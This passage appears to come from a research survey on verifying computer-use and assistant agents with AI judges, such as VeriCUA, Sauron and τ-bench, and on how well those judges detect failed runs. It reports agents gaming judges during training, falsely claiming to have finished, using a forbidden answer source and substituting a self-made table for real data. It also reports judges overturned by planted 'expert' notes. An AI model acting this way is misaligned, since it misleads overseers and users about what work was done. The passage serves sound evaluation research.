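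The theory is about people comparing pairs of runs, and it assumes an evaluator who weighs probabilities far more systematically than real people do, but the argument carries over to a phone judge that returns 1 or 0. If the judge rejects successes that it can't see, such as songs added to a queue, the agent can earn more reward by opening the queue, so training pushes it toward successes that are easy to see. This wastes a step, but the task still gets done. *SmartSnap*, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), trains agents to collect such evidence on purpose. If the judge accepts any page of flights with the right headings, the agent can earn the reward without finding the cheapest flight, and training then pushes it toward failures that look like successes.

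Lang and colleagues also show that the gap between true and apparent value disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. A fixed judge can't adjust as the agent changes, so it keeps accepting a convincing results page even after the agent has learned to produce such pages without doing the work.

Experiments outside phone use support the distinction between errors that an agent can exploit and errors that it can't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and coding. In one, the experimenters reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, so the model couldn't learn to cause the errors. It still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", which the model could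 learn to write. The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

Similar failures occur when the judge works from images or sees only part of a run. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a vision-language model's verdicts collected high rewards on a simulated assembly task without ever completing it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, found that when the reward depended only on the final answer, small search agents went from almost never using a forbidden source of answers to using it nearly every time.

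False credit does not always grow, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained coding models on tests that accepted some wrong programs, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat. Those errors came from gaps in the tests for particular tasks, and a model may not find such gaps or be able to use them on other tasks. It is unclear whether false credit grew among Wang and colleagues' agents. The agents trained on judges had lower success rates, but this could be because they learned to mislead the judges or because they simply learned less from unreliable rewards.

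One common defense against false credit is to ask the judge several times and reward a run only if every answer is positive, as a system called ZeroGUI does with screenshots. This filters out mistakes that the judge makes in only some of its answers, but it helps much less when a failed run looks successful in every screenshot.

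## Reading the machine itself: desktop and phone agents

On a test phone or computer, a judge can inspect the device after the agent stops instead of relying on a recording. It can open another screen, read a file or query an app's database, which lets it catch failures that look like successes in every screenshot.

### What a screen hides

An app shows only part of what it stores. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that has to take two photos. The screenshots don't show whether the phone saved both, so even a person looking at them could not be sure. The paper's system sends a second agent to check the gallery, where any new photos appear.

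A screen can hide unsaved edits and operations that failed without a warning. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that machines in different states can produce identical screenshots. Their paper, *VeriCUA*, is separate from Sun and colleagues' system of the same name.

A screenshot can also fail to show that an agent succeeded. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, the agent had to fill a playback queue in a given order. The app's database contained the right queue, but a judge that saw only the last screenshot rejected the run.

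Checking the machine can also correct a judge's misreading of the screen. In one run from Dai and colleagues, an agent correctly moved a note called shy_king_copy.md, then went back to the old folder, which still contained final_shy_king_copy.md. A judge reading the cluttered screen was misled by the similar name and rejected the run. The second agent checked the machine and found the note in its new folder.

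### How VeriCUA sorts evidence

Sun and colleagues, at Google and the University of Hong Kong, built VeriCUA to check requirements against whatever evidence is available. It first inspects the machine to find which apps, folders and databases exist. It then lists the instruction's requirements and looks for evidence for each one.

VeriCUA's distinction between asserted and attested evidence depends on timing as well as source. A screenshot of a completed form, taken just before the agent presses "Save", is only asserted evidence that the app saved the form. VeriCUA also separates persistent state, such as files, from volatile state, such as what the screen currently shows.

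| Evidence | Class | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's completion message, reasoning or action log | Asserted | – |
| A recorded screenshot from before the action | Asserted | – |
| A recorded screenshot from after the action | Attested | – |
| A new screenshot of the machine | Attested | Volatile |
| A file, database record or stored setting | Attested | Persistent |

When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it marks each requirement as follows:

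- **Met:** one piece of attested, persistent evidence confirms it.
- **Unmet:** two separate checks contradict it.
- **Unknown:** the evidence does neither.

The verdict is success if every mandatory requirement is met and failure if any is unmet. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains.

Asking for two contradictions but only one confirmation makes sense when the evidence comes from searches, because finding a file shows that it exists, while failing to find it may only mean the judge looked in the wrong folder.

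### Three clips for one video

In a run on AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, the task called for one video, but the agent recorded three and reported that it had finished. A judge given the last screenshot accepted the run, and so did a checking script that a language model had written for the task.

VeriCUA checked the agent's report against the phone's media store, which records every clip. It can tell new clips from old ones by comparing the store with a copy of the app data from before the run. The comparison showed three new clips, but the user wanted one.

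The verdict also depends on how VeriCUA interprets the request. Its instructions define "one video" as exactly one new video. The same records would have met a looser requirement that a new video exist. Dai and colleagues' system could make this mistake, because it checks the task "Take one photo" by finding the most recent photo in the gallery, which would be there however many photos the agent had taken.

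### Results on phones and desktops

Sun and colleagues compared three judges on AndroidWorld, on the desktop benchmark OSWorld and on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. All three judges used Gemini 3 Flash. The screenshot judge received the instruction and the last screen, while the script could read anything on the machine. The labels came from the official checkers, and VeriCUA's abstentions counted as rejections.

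| Benchmark | Judge | False positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 82.4% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 90.5% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 75.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 79.5% |
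| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 86.4% |

The AndroidWorld rates come from few runs. The published scores imply that 41 of 74 runs failed and that VeriCUA accepted 3 of those failures, the screenshot judge 6 and the script 8. Eight of 41 is 20%, so the script's published rate of 16.9% looks slightly too low. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 28 of 201 failures, the screenshot judge 56 and the script 52.

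Sun and colleagues say that about 18 of those 28 runs were successes that the official checker had wrongly marked as failures. The other judges' false positives probably include some of the same runs, so correcting the labels would lower their false positive rates too. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA can read every data store that the official checker reads. If the checker's rules miss something on the screen, a judge relying on the same data may miss it too, and the two will still agree.

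Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA on AndroidWorld again, letting it inspect the screen but not files or databases. It accepted 19 of the 33 successes, compared with 29 when it could read stored data, and it accepted 3 failures either way. In this test, access to stored data let VeriCUA confirm successes on which it would otherwise have abstained, but didn't reduce false credit. The rule that favors persistent evidence may explain part of the difference, because a screenshot is volatile.

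A stronger model didn't make up for the missing evidence. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the screenshot judge got only one more AndroidWorld run right.

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished, more than either of the other judges. On ScienceBoard, the script rejected hardly any of these runs, even though it accepted only 28 of the 129 failures, so most of the failures must have ended without a false claim. A judge can miss nearly all the failures that the agent reports as successes and still have an overall false positive rate that looks acceptable.

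### Looking in the wrong place

The scripts could run any command on the phone, while VeriCUA was limited to a fixed set of read-only queries. But a model wrote each script from the instruction and a general description of the device, and the script ran only once. If an app keeps its notes in an unexpected folder, such a script searches the wrong place and can't try again.

Sun and colleagues give this as a reason for the scripts' poor results, especially on ScienceBoard's specialized software, but they don't count the errors it caused. VeriCUA also has the record from before the run, several checks for each requirement and the option to abstain, and any of these could explain part of its lead. Still, a script that queries the wrong folder lacks evidence just as a judge with one screenshot does.

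An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows that a poorly directed search can make judgments worse. They judged one agent's AndroidWorld runs with and without a second agent that explored the phone after each run. The rates below follow from their published results.

| What the judge had | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The recording only | 16% | 6% |
| Also a search with a generic question | 6% | 15% |
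| Also a search with a specific question | 4% | 13% |
| The same, with both agents' findings summarized as claims | 7% | 6% |

The generic question was which "key states" to check to verify the task. Searching with it reduced false credit but more than doubled the share of successes that the judge rejected. A likely reason is that the second agent often failed to reach the right screen, and the judge treated the missing evidence as proof of failure. The second agent completed only 67% of its search tasks on AndroidWorld. Summarizing the findings brought the rejections back down, so part of the problem was also how the judge read them. With little more than 100 runs, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

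In a system from Wang, Lu and colleagues, a small trained model decides what to check and a second agent searches for the evidence by operating the interface. On 414 OSWorld runs, the system's agreement with the official checker rose from 74.1% without searching to 82.0% with up to two rounds of searching.

They also examined 33 OSWorld runs whose recordings omit the state that decides the outcome, though that state can still be found through the interface. In one run, the task was to turn off Presenter Console. The trained model directed the second agent to Tools → Options, and the agent found the setting in two steps. Another judge named the setting but not its location, and the second agent gave up after nine steps. Across the 33 runs, 61.9% of the second agent's actions were aimed at relevant evidence when the trained model directed it, compared with 47.6% when GPT-5.4 did.

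These percentages measure where the judges looked, not whether their verdicts were right. On the full set of OSWorld runs, GPT-5.4 agreed with the checker 81.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the trained model. The trained model led by much more on phone tasks, with 77.5% against GPT-5.4's 64.0%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues then used the trained model's verdicts to train an agent. The agent solved 132 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 123 before training. This gain is weak evidence about the value of inspecting the machine, because the judge requested a search in only 4.3% of the training runs.

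### What abstaining costs

VeriCUA gave no verdict on 18% of AndroidWorld runs, 22% of OSWorld runs and 30% of ScienceBoard runs. Its verdicts on the rest were correct 95%, 89% and 92% of the time, respectively. The published rates show roughly what it abstained on.

| Benchmark | Abstentions | Successes among them | Successes it called failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 13 of 74 | 4 | 0 |
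| OSWorld | about 79 of 361 | about 42 | about 4 |
| ScienceBoard | about 50 of 169 | about 13 | about 3 |

Nearly all the successes that VeriCUA missed were runs on which it abstained. On OSWorld these were about a quarter of all successes, and on ScienceBoard about a third. A developer selecting training examples would lose them, which may be acceptable if there are plenty of runs. Abstentions also affect measurements of an agent's success rate. If they count as failures, the OSWorld agent's rate is 39% by VeriCUA's judgments, compared with 44% by the official checker.

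Counting abstentions as rejections also makes VeriCUA's false positive rates look better. If it had instead decided the runs it abstained on by coin toss, its false positive rates would have been about 18%, 23% and 20%, close to those of the other two judges. Its accuracy would have been about 87%, 80% and 79%, still higher than theirs. So VeriCUA does judge better, but much of its advantage in false positive rate comes from withholding approval when it can't decide.

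Wang, Lu and colleagues made the opposite choice and trained their judge to give a verdict even when it is unsure. In training, it loses 1 point for ending without a verdict and at most 0.7 for a wrong one. VeriCUA also returns a verdict when it has only a recording and its checks are inconclusive. It falls back on the verdict that the model gave before the checks began, which happened on 23% of WebArena runs.

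### The same judge with and without the machine

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested how much access to the environment helps when the judge model stays the same. They replayed each agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge inspect it with tools. They scored verdicts by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

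Access raised the average F1 by 0.13. This average includes web searches, where the judge looks things up online and has no machine state to read.

| Tasks | GPT-5-mini, without / with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, without / with access |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 60.4% / 67.5% | 60.3% / 72.6% |
| Databases | 65.5% / 67.3% | 66.3% / 72.7% |
| Presentations | 45.1% / 76.3% | 58.4% / 83.1% |
| Text documents | 48.4% / 72.2% | 69.8% / 78.6% |
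| Spreadsheets | 64.4% / 81.9% | 70.1% / 79.7% |
| Web search, broad | 60.8% / 65.9% | 63.7% / 72.5% |
| Web search, deep | 68.4% / 75.7% | 62.9% / 82.1% |

The gain from access to the machine was largest for presentations and smallest for databases. A judge can learn little about a finished slide from a list of clicks, but a record of database work probably already contains the queries and their results. Access therefore adds less when the transcript is already informative.

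The database scores are also low in absolute terms. If half the runs are successes, a judge that accepts every run has an F1 of 67%. The file and database sets are roughly balanced, so GPT-5-mini did hardly better on databases than such a judge would, even when it could query them. The choice of model also matters. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1% without access, more than GPT-5-mini with it (72.4%).

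### Can the transcript bias a judge that is able to check?

A judge that can inspect the machine usually receives the transcript as well, including the agent's claim to have succeeded. Reading the transcript first might bias the judge, so that it gives too little weight to what it then finds on the machine. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem but didn't vary whether the judge read the transcript before or after inspecting the state, so its results are only indirect evidence on whether this happens.

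They gave judges the full transcript and tools for inspecting the result, and recorded the majority verdict from three attempts. Then they repeated the test with a false note in the judge's instructions that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how many originally correct verdicts became wrong. The last column also covers web search, terminal and coding tasks.

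| Judge | AJ-Bench files | AJ-Bench databases | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 48% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 77% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 48% | 28% |

The effect is too large to be mostly noise, although some verdicts would have changed if the judges had been asked again without a note, and each database figure comes from only 46 to 61 runs. A much weaker note, whose author admitted to only skimming the run, overturned 8% of correct verdicts across all judges and datasets, compared with 26% for the expert's note.

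In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the 200 new rows and confirmed that the agent had followed the rules, but then wrote that it would defer to the expert and marked the run as a failure. Brown and colleagues classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it, which more access to the machine would not have prevented.

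In other cases the note changed what evidence the judge collected. In one, an agent was supposed to analyze a company database with about 300,000 employees but instead analyzed a 12-row table it had made itself. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the substitution and gave the work 25 points out of 100 for completeness. With a note that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30. It never queried the real tables, though it had seen them listed, and gave the work 95 points.

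An agent's own claim of success probably has a weaker effect than the expert's note. On four of the five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes asserting success did (61% versus 34% on the database runs).

Brown and colleagues also tested where the note appears. In this test, Sonnet had to mark which kinds of error a failed run contained, and the note claimed that the run contained all of them. Sonnet marked 77% of the errors it had previously left unmarked when the note was in the judge's instructions, and 43% when the note was a message from the agent at the end of the transcript. The agent message is the version closest to an agent's closing statement, although it still cited an expert, which agents don't normally do.

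VeriCUA offers some protection against this kind of bias because fixed rules turn the model's recorded findings into a verdict. The model can't confirm 200 rows and then adopt someone else's opinion as the verdict. But it still chooses which tables to query, and the rules can't correct for a table it never opened.

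## Final state and transcript together: personal-assistant agents

A judge that can inspect the machine may still need the transcript, because some requirements leave no trace in files or databases. Sanayei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, measured what a judge gains from having the transcript as well as the final state. They had five judging systems, including their own, Sauron, grade the same recorded runs.

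The agent is a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8. It handles requests such as auditing the user's subscriptions or preparing a morning brief in a simulated environment of personal data. The team drew 100 runs from an internal collection of 700, balancing long and short runs and large and small rubrics. The median run has 53 recorded events and 20 tool calls.

The judges mark each criterion in a run's rubric as met or unmet, rather than giving one verdict per run. The 100 rubrics contain 2,586 criteria in total. Two annotators labeled every criterion, and both could see the transcript, the final response and the state before and after the run. They agreed on 95% of the criteria, and a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet.

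Of these criteria, 2,175 concern the outcome and 411 the process. A language model sorted them by the evidence each one needs, so "process" also covers criteria that compare a saved value with what a tool returned. A manual check of 200 criteria agreed with the model on 99%.

### Three criteria for one report

In one run, the user asked the agent to track February spending and update a house-fund report. After 19 tool calls, the agent replied only that it had updated the report. The rubric has 30 criteria, including these:

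| Criterion | Evidence needed | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The stored house-fund goal is $20,000 | State | The stored goal is $20,000, so the criterion is met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data the agent retrieved | State and transcript | The report has $1,147 but the lookup returned $1,832.48, so the criterion is unmet |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Transcript | The lookup came first, so the criterion is met |

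A judge that saw only the saved report would see a plausible Amazon total. If the judge could query the account, it might find the mismatch, but no query would show when the agent had looked at the Chase account. The agent's reply is only asserted evidence in VeriCUA's terms, and it does not settle any of the three.

### Five judges on the same runs

All five judges received the agent's final response, and all used GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison below. F1 here treats an unmet criterion as the positive case, so it measures how well a judge finds failures. The last two columns count false credit (unmet criteria the judge accepted) and false rejections (met criteria it rejected). The published rates imply about 775 unmet and 1,810 met criteria.

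| Judge | Evidence besides the response | F1, all | F1, process | F1, outcome | False credit | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 131 | 557 |
| Archipelago | Changes between the first and last state | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 60 | 64 |
| Gandalf | State, inspected with tools | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 43 | 78 |
| Sauron | State and transcript, inspected with tools | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 21 | 44 |
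| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and transcript | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 111 | 1,093 |

Most of the improvement comes from showing the judge the final state. Autorubric, which saw only the response, made 688 errors, while the two judges that also saw the state made 121 and 124. Sauron made 65. Autorubric's errors were mostly false rejections, probably because a reply as short as the one about the house fund doesn't mention most of what the rubric asks for.

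A rubric criterion that gives the house-fund goal as $20,000 also shows the judge what to look for, as the required amount did in the refund example.

Sauron's lead over Gandalf is larger on process criteria (0.07) than on outcome criteria (0.03), as one would expect if the transcript is responsible. Gandalf still reaches 0.90 on process criteria because some of them leave evidence in the state and a judge can guess others from the response. Process and outcome scores are not directly comparable, because the published figures imply that about half of the process criteria were unmet, compared with about a quarter of the outcome criteria. A judge that marked everything unmet would therefore score about 0.7 on process and 0.4 on outcome, so Autorubric's 0.77 on process is much less impressive than it looks.

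Sanayei and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven other models, and Sauron had the highest F1 with each. The choice of model mattered about as much as the transcript. Sauron scored 0.91 with the small GPT-5.6 Luna, below Gandalf's 0.92 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Access is not enough

Agent-as-a-Judge can open the same two sources as Sauron, yet its F1 of 0.52 is close to the 0.46 scored by a judge that marks every criterion unmet. Agent-as-a-Judge rejected 60% of the criteria the agent had met.

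Its designers built it for code-generation tasks. It locates files, reads them, retrieves parts of the transcript and gives a verdict, in that fixed order. Like the one-time scripts in the VeriCUA comparison, it can't try again if the decisive value is somewhere else, so the judging model may lack evidence that the system could have opened.

Results with Gemini 3.7 Flash fit this explanation. Agent-as-a-Judge scored about the same with this model (0.54) but mostly made the opposite error, accepting 410 unmet criteria and rejecting only 187 met ones. A judge that lacks the evidence for a criterion has to guess, and the two models seem to guess differently. The recorded token counts also suggest that Agent-as-a-Judge read very little, less than half as much text as Autorubric. But it cost nearly as much to run as Sauron, so the counts may be incomplete.

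Gandalf's developers at Handshake AI also compared these judges. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used 24 runs of a different personal assistant, with 396 criteria and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model. They gave Autorubric the full transcript, which Sanayei and colleagues had withheld in their main comparison.

| Judge | Main evidence | F1 |
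|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | State, inspected with tools | 0.955 |
| Autorubric | Full transcript | 0.934 |
| Archipelago | State changes | 0.842 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through its own tools | 0.827 |

About 60% of these criteria were unmet, so marking everything unmet would score 0.747. Agent-as-a-Judge again did poorly. Archipelago, which had matched Gandalf on Scale AI's runs, marked half of the met criteria here as unmet. Dücker and colleagues suggest that a file snapshot is a poor record when the evidence is in the tools' actions, such as sending a message or creating a calendar event.

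In this test, judging from the transcript alone worked nearly as well as inspecting the state. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of state inspection, because Gandalf's workspace also held a readable copy of the transcript, although Gandalf's instructions didn't mention the copy. Each team's system also came first on that team's own data.

How much a transcript adds depends on the rubric's criteria. Dücker and colleagues also graded 24 investment-banking tasks, where the agent delivers spreadsheets and slides. RewardKit, a judge similar to Gandalf, scored 0.885 with its default view of the files and 0.884 when the team added the transcript, the task instruction and access to the market-data tools.

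### Taking the transcript away

The five judges differ in their instructions and procedures as well as their evidence. To isolate the transcript's effect, Sanayei and colleagues removed Sauron's tools for reading it and kept everything else the same, including the model and budget. F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81. No other change they tried had nearly as large an effect.

The figure is probably too high for ordinary runs. To save money, the team used a smaller set of 860 criteria, and 354 of them came from runs with planted faults, many of which appear only in the transcript. On the 100 ordinary runs, Gandalf, which didn't see the transcript, was only 0.04 behind. The team didn't test Sauron with the transcript but without the state.

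Sauron normally reads the transcript in small pieces, by searching for an event and then opening it. Giving the model the whole transcript raised F1 by just 0.01 and tripled the cost, so reading selectively lost little evidence.

### Planting faults in recorded runs

To test how well judges detect failures, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs from other runs of the same assistant. In each pair, one copy has a planted fault and the other is a clean control. The judge applies the same kind of criterion to both.

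There are 13 kinds of fault, with 49 pairs each. For example, the team deleted a successful tool call, moved a call to after the final reply, or added a claim about an action the agent never took. They edited the recordings instead of rerunning the agent, so they knew the correct verdict for each copy.

For each kind of fault, D is the share of faulty copies that the judge gets right, and F is the share of clean copies that it gets wrong. The overall score is the average of D − F over the 13 kinds. A judge that marks every criterion unmet catches all the ordinary faults but also wrongly flags every clean copy, so D − F is zero.

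In only one of the thirteen kinds is "met" the correct verdict for both copies. In that kind, a service returns an error, but the criterion only asks whether the agent attempted the action. A judge that marks everything met therefore scores 1 on this kind and 0 on the other twelve, for an overall score of 1/13, or about 0.08.

For this test, the team also gave Gandalf and Autorubric the full transcript.

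| Judge | Evidence besides the response | All 13 kinds | Silent write failure | State mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and transcript | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Autorubric | Full transcript | 0.71 | −0.20 | −0.94 |
| Gandalf | State and full transcript | 0.67 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Archipelago | State changes | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls. Agent-as-a-Judge scored 0.36. Without the transcript, Gandalf scored 0.09 and Autorubric scored −0.17, so the transcript made a large difference to both.

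Sauron scored lowest, at 0.69, on calls moved to a point after the final reply. Autorubric, which was given the whole transcript in order, scored 1.00 on these calls.

### Silent writes and contradicted claims

In a silent write failure, a tool reports a value that is missing from the final state. The team created this fault by deleting the value from the state and leaving the transcript unchanged. To create a state mismatch, they replaced a value in the state with one that contradicted the transcript or the final response.

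Both faults therefore leave the transcript unchanged. Autorubric could not open the state, so its input was the same for the faulty copy and the control, and its score should have been near zero, not −0.94.

The scoring of missing verdicts explains the difference. If a judge declines to answer, the test counts an error on both copies. Suppose a judge with identical inputs marks a share u of the criteria unmet and a share m met. Then D = u and F = 1 − m, so

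D − F = u + m − 1,

which is minus the share of cases without a verdict. Apart from chance, Autorubric must have given no usable verdict in about 94% of the mismatch cases and 20% of the silent writes. Sanayei and colleagues interpret a negative score as flagging clean copies more often than faulty ones. In Autorubric's case it more likely reflects a judge that declined to decide without the evidence.

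Gandalf's low scores are more worrying because it could open the state. It spent an average of 66 seconds on each case with the transcript and 140 seconds without it, and Sanayei and colleagues say it explored the environment more without one. The transcript may therefore have made it less likely to check the state, though the times don't show which files it skipped. Some of its errors may also be cases where it gave no verdict.

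Archipelago compares snapshots, so it caught every deleted value. It did less well on mismatches, probably because the original value sometimes appeared only in the transcript. Its scores on the other 11 kinds average about −0.05. Its overall score is 0.08, the same as a judge would get by marking everything as met.

Writes also fail silently in real use. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes an agent that tried to save a technical report containing a redacted access key. A safety filter in the agent's software recognized the start of the key and blocked the write without returning a structured error message. The agent then retried with the same text.

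State checks can also be misleading on real systems. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that a service may accept a write but briefly keep returning the old value. A judge that checks too soon would then report a silent failure that never happened. A service may also apply only part of a write, so finding one expected change doesn't prove that the rest went through. The planted faults are simpler, with one value missing or changed in a fixed snapshot.

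Some failures may not show up in either the final state or the transcript. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured failures in 15 real APIs whose responses looked successful but did not answer the request. If an agent accurately copies a wrong count from such a response into a report, the state and the transcript agree. To catch the error, the judge would need to know the right count or find it independently.

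### Checking each claim against its source

Sauron separates looking for evidence from checking it. One model call, the investigator, searches the state and the transcript and proposes claims. Each claim must name a location, such as a tool result or a stored value. A verifier then retrieves what is stored there and compares it with the claim. If the investigator claims that a lookup returned $200 and the record shows $250, the verifier rejects the claim and returns it with a reason. It also rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve, such as a claim that the agent emailed a report when there is no record of the email.

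A program checks exact claims, such as a stored number or the order of two events. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that is given only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence the result. For example, the call might have to decide whether a report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases.

The investigator can then propose a verdict, but Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it. If the budget runs out first, the criterion counts as unmet, with a note that evidence was missing. VeriCUA would abstain in that situation.

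In the test on 860 criteria, turning off the claim checks lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40%. Turning off only the model call for interpretive claims lowered F1 by the same amount, so the benefit comes from that call. The checks help with misread evidence because they catch conclusions that go beyond their source. Like VeriCUA's rules, they can't help when the model never opens the right source.

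The checks also improve results too little to explain most of Sauron's lead on planted faults. Its instructions probably matter more. Sauron's investigator has instructions to look for contradictions between the transcript and the state, while the other judges kept their standard instructions. Some of Sauron's built-in checks, such as whether a call happened or which of two events came first, also closely match particular faults. The team finalized the prompts on separate runs before the test, but the same people designed the judge and the faults.

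*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that a judge's access to the record doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. The benchmark includes office tasks that forbid certain actions. In one, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people named Zhang, and writing to any of them without asking breaks the rules. A program checks the tool calls and the services' logs for forbidden actions.

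A judge running on Gemini 3 Flash read the full transcript and the program's source code, and missed 12 of the 27 violations that the program had found. When it also received the complete service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Human annotators who didn't know which system had flagged a case agreed with the program on all 12. The test covers only violations the program found, so it can't show whether the program missed any.

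Programs mattered much more in that test than in Sauron, where a model could do the exact checks instead without lowering F1. This is probably because Sauron's checker receives one claim and a short passage, while the judge in *Claw-Eval* had to apply a rule to a whole run. Gemini 3 Flash is also weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other recent systems divide the work similarly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also separates extracting claims from reviewing evidence, and was more accurate than the best simpler judge in its test on 445 runs of command-line tasks. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers, uses the state to judge whether the agent met a requirement whenever the state can show it, and does not let evidence from the transcript change that result. It uses the transcript only to judge what the state can't show, including whether the agent reached a correct result by breaking procedure.

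### Errors that nobody planted

Planted faults are isolated and have a known answer, so a 97% detection rate on them is weak evidence of how well Sauron detects messier failures. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on TRAIL, a set of 148 recorded runs in which annotators had marked 841 real errors. These runs come from other agents working on research and software tasks, and no final state is available.

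On the 117 research runs, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol found 73% of the marked error locations on average, compared with 53% for Gandalf and 55% for TRAIL's own judge. It identified both the location and the type in only 44% of cases. Its F1 for identifying the types of error in a run was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for each of the other two. Sauron still leads on these real errors, but its scores are far below the near-perfect ones from the planted-fault test.

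The 100 assistant runs are limited evidence because they all come from one agent in one simulated environment, and people had written and reviewed the rubrics before any judge saw them. Sanayei and colleagues haven't trained an agent on Sauron's verdicts, so it is unknown whether an agent could learn to mislead Sauron, for example by leaving persuasive text in a file.

### Disagreements about the criteria

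The team reviewed all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with the human labels on the 100 runs and attributed only three to the evidence. In two, Sauron ran out of budget, and in the third it accepted a milestone labeled "LLC filed" as proof that a company had been registered. The other 62 came from different readings of the criterion.

| Cause of disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sauron read a requirement more strictly than the annotators | 34 |
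| Sauron read a description of bad behavior more broadly | 14 |
| Sauron read a requirement more leniently | 6 |
| Sauron misunderstood the criterion or a condition in it | 5 |
| Sauron and the annotators recorded the same finding in opposite ways | 3 |
| Sauron ran out of budget or missed a violation | 3 |

One criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave the date as "May 22", which Sauron rejected and the annotators accepted. Another criterion required a report to state debt payments of $2,040. The report listed payments of $1,470 and $570, which Sauron accepted and the annotators rejected.

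To settle these two cases, the criteria would need to specify whether the year or the total had to appear. More evidence would not help. The annotators had the same difficulty to some extent, disagreeing on about 130 criteria before the senior annotator stepped in. That is twice as many as Sauron later got wrong when measured against their final labels.

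## A hidden target to compare with: tool-using agents in τ-bench and MM-ToolSandBox

Most of Sauron's disagreements with the annotators were about how to read a criterion. τ-bench avoids that problem by defining the right result as an exact database, which a program compares with the database the agent leaves behind. The program can't misread evidence the way a language model can, so when it gives false credit, either the comparison leaves out something that matters or the target is wrong.

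### How τ-bench grades a run

Besides the correct database changes, the hidden annotation can list facts that the agent has to tell the customer. A second hidden text, the instruction, tells a language model how to play the customer. Yao and colleagues grade a run as follows:

1. The agent and the simulated customer talk until the customer ends the conversation.
2. A program applies the annotated changes to the starting database and compares the result with the agent's final database. The score r_action is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are not.
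3. The program searches the agent's messages for the required pieces of text. The score r_output is 1 if they are all there and 0 if any is missing.

The reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

so a run passes only if both checks succeed.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The store allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves her more, but she wants to know both amounts. The annotation contains one change, the return of the bottle to her credit card, and two required texts, "54.04" and "41.64". An agent fails the first check if it exchanges the furniture instead, and the second if it returns the bottle but never mentions $41.64. The agent's phrasing and the information it looks up don't affect the result.

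An exact comparison is only fair if the task has one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that settle the customer's choices in advance, such as the payment method. They ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each task and revised the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. For retail, they ran every task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. This is a good way to find targets that a competent agent can't reach, but it won't find targets that are too easy, because agents do well on those.

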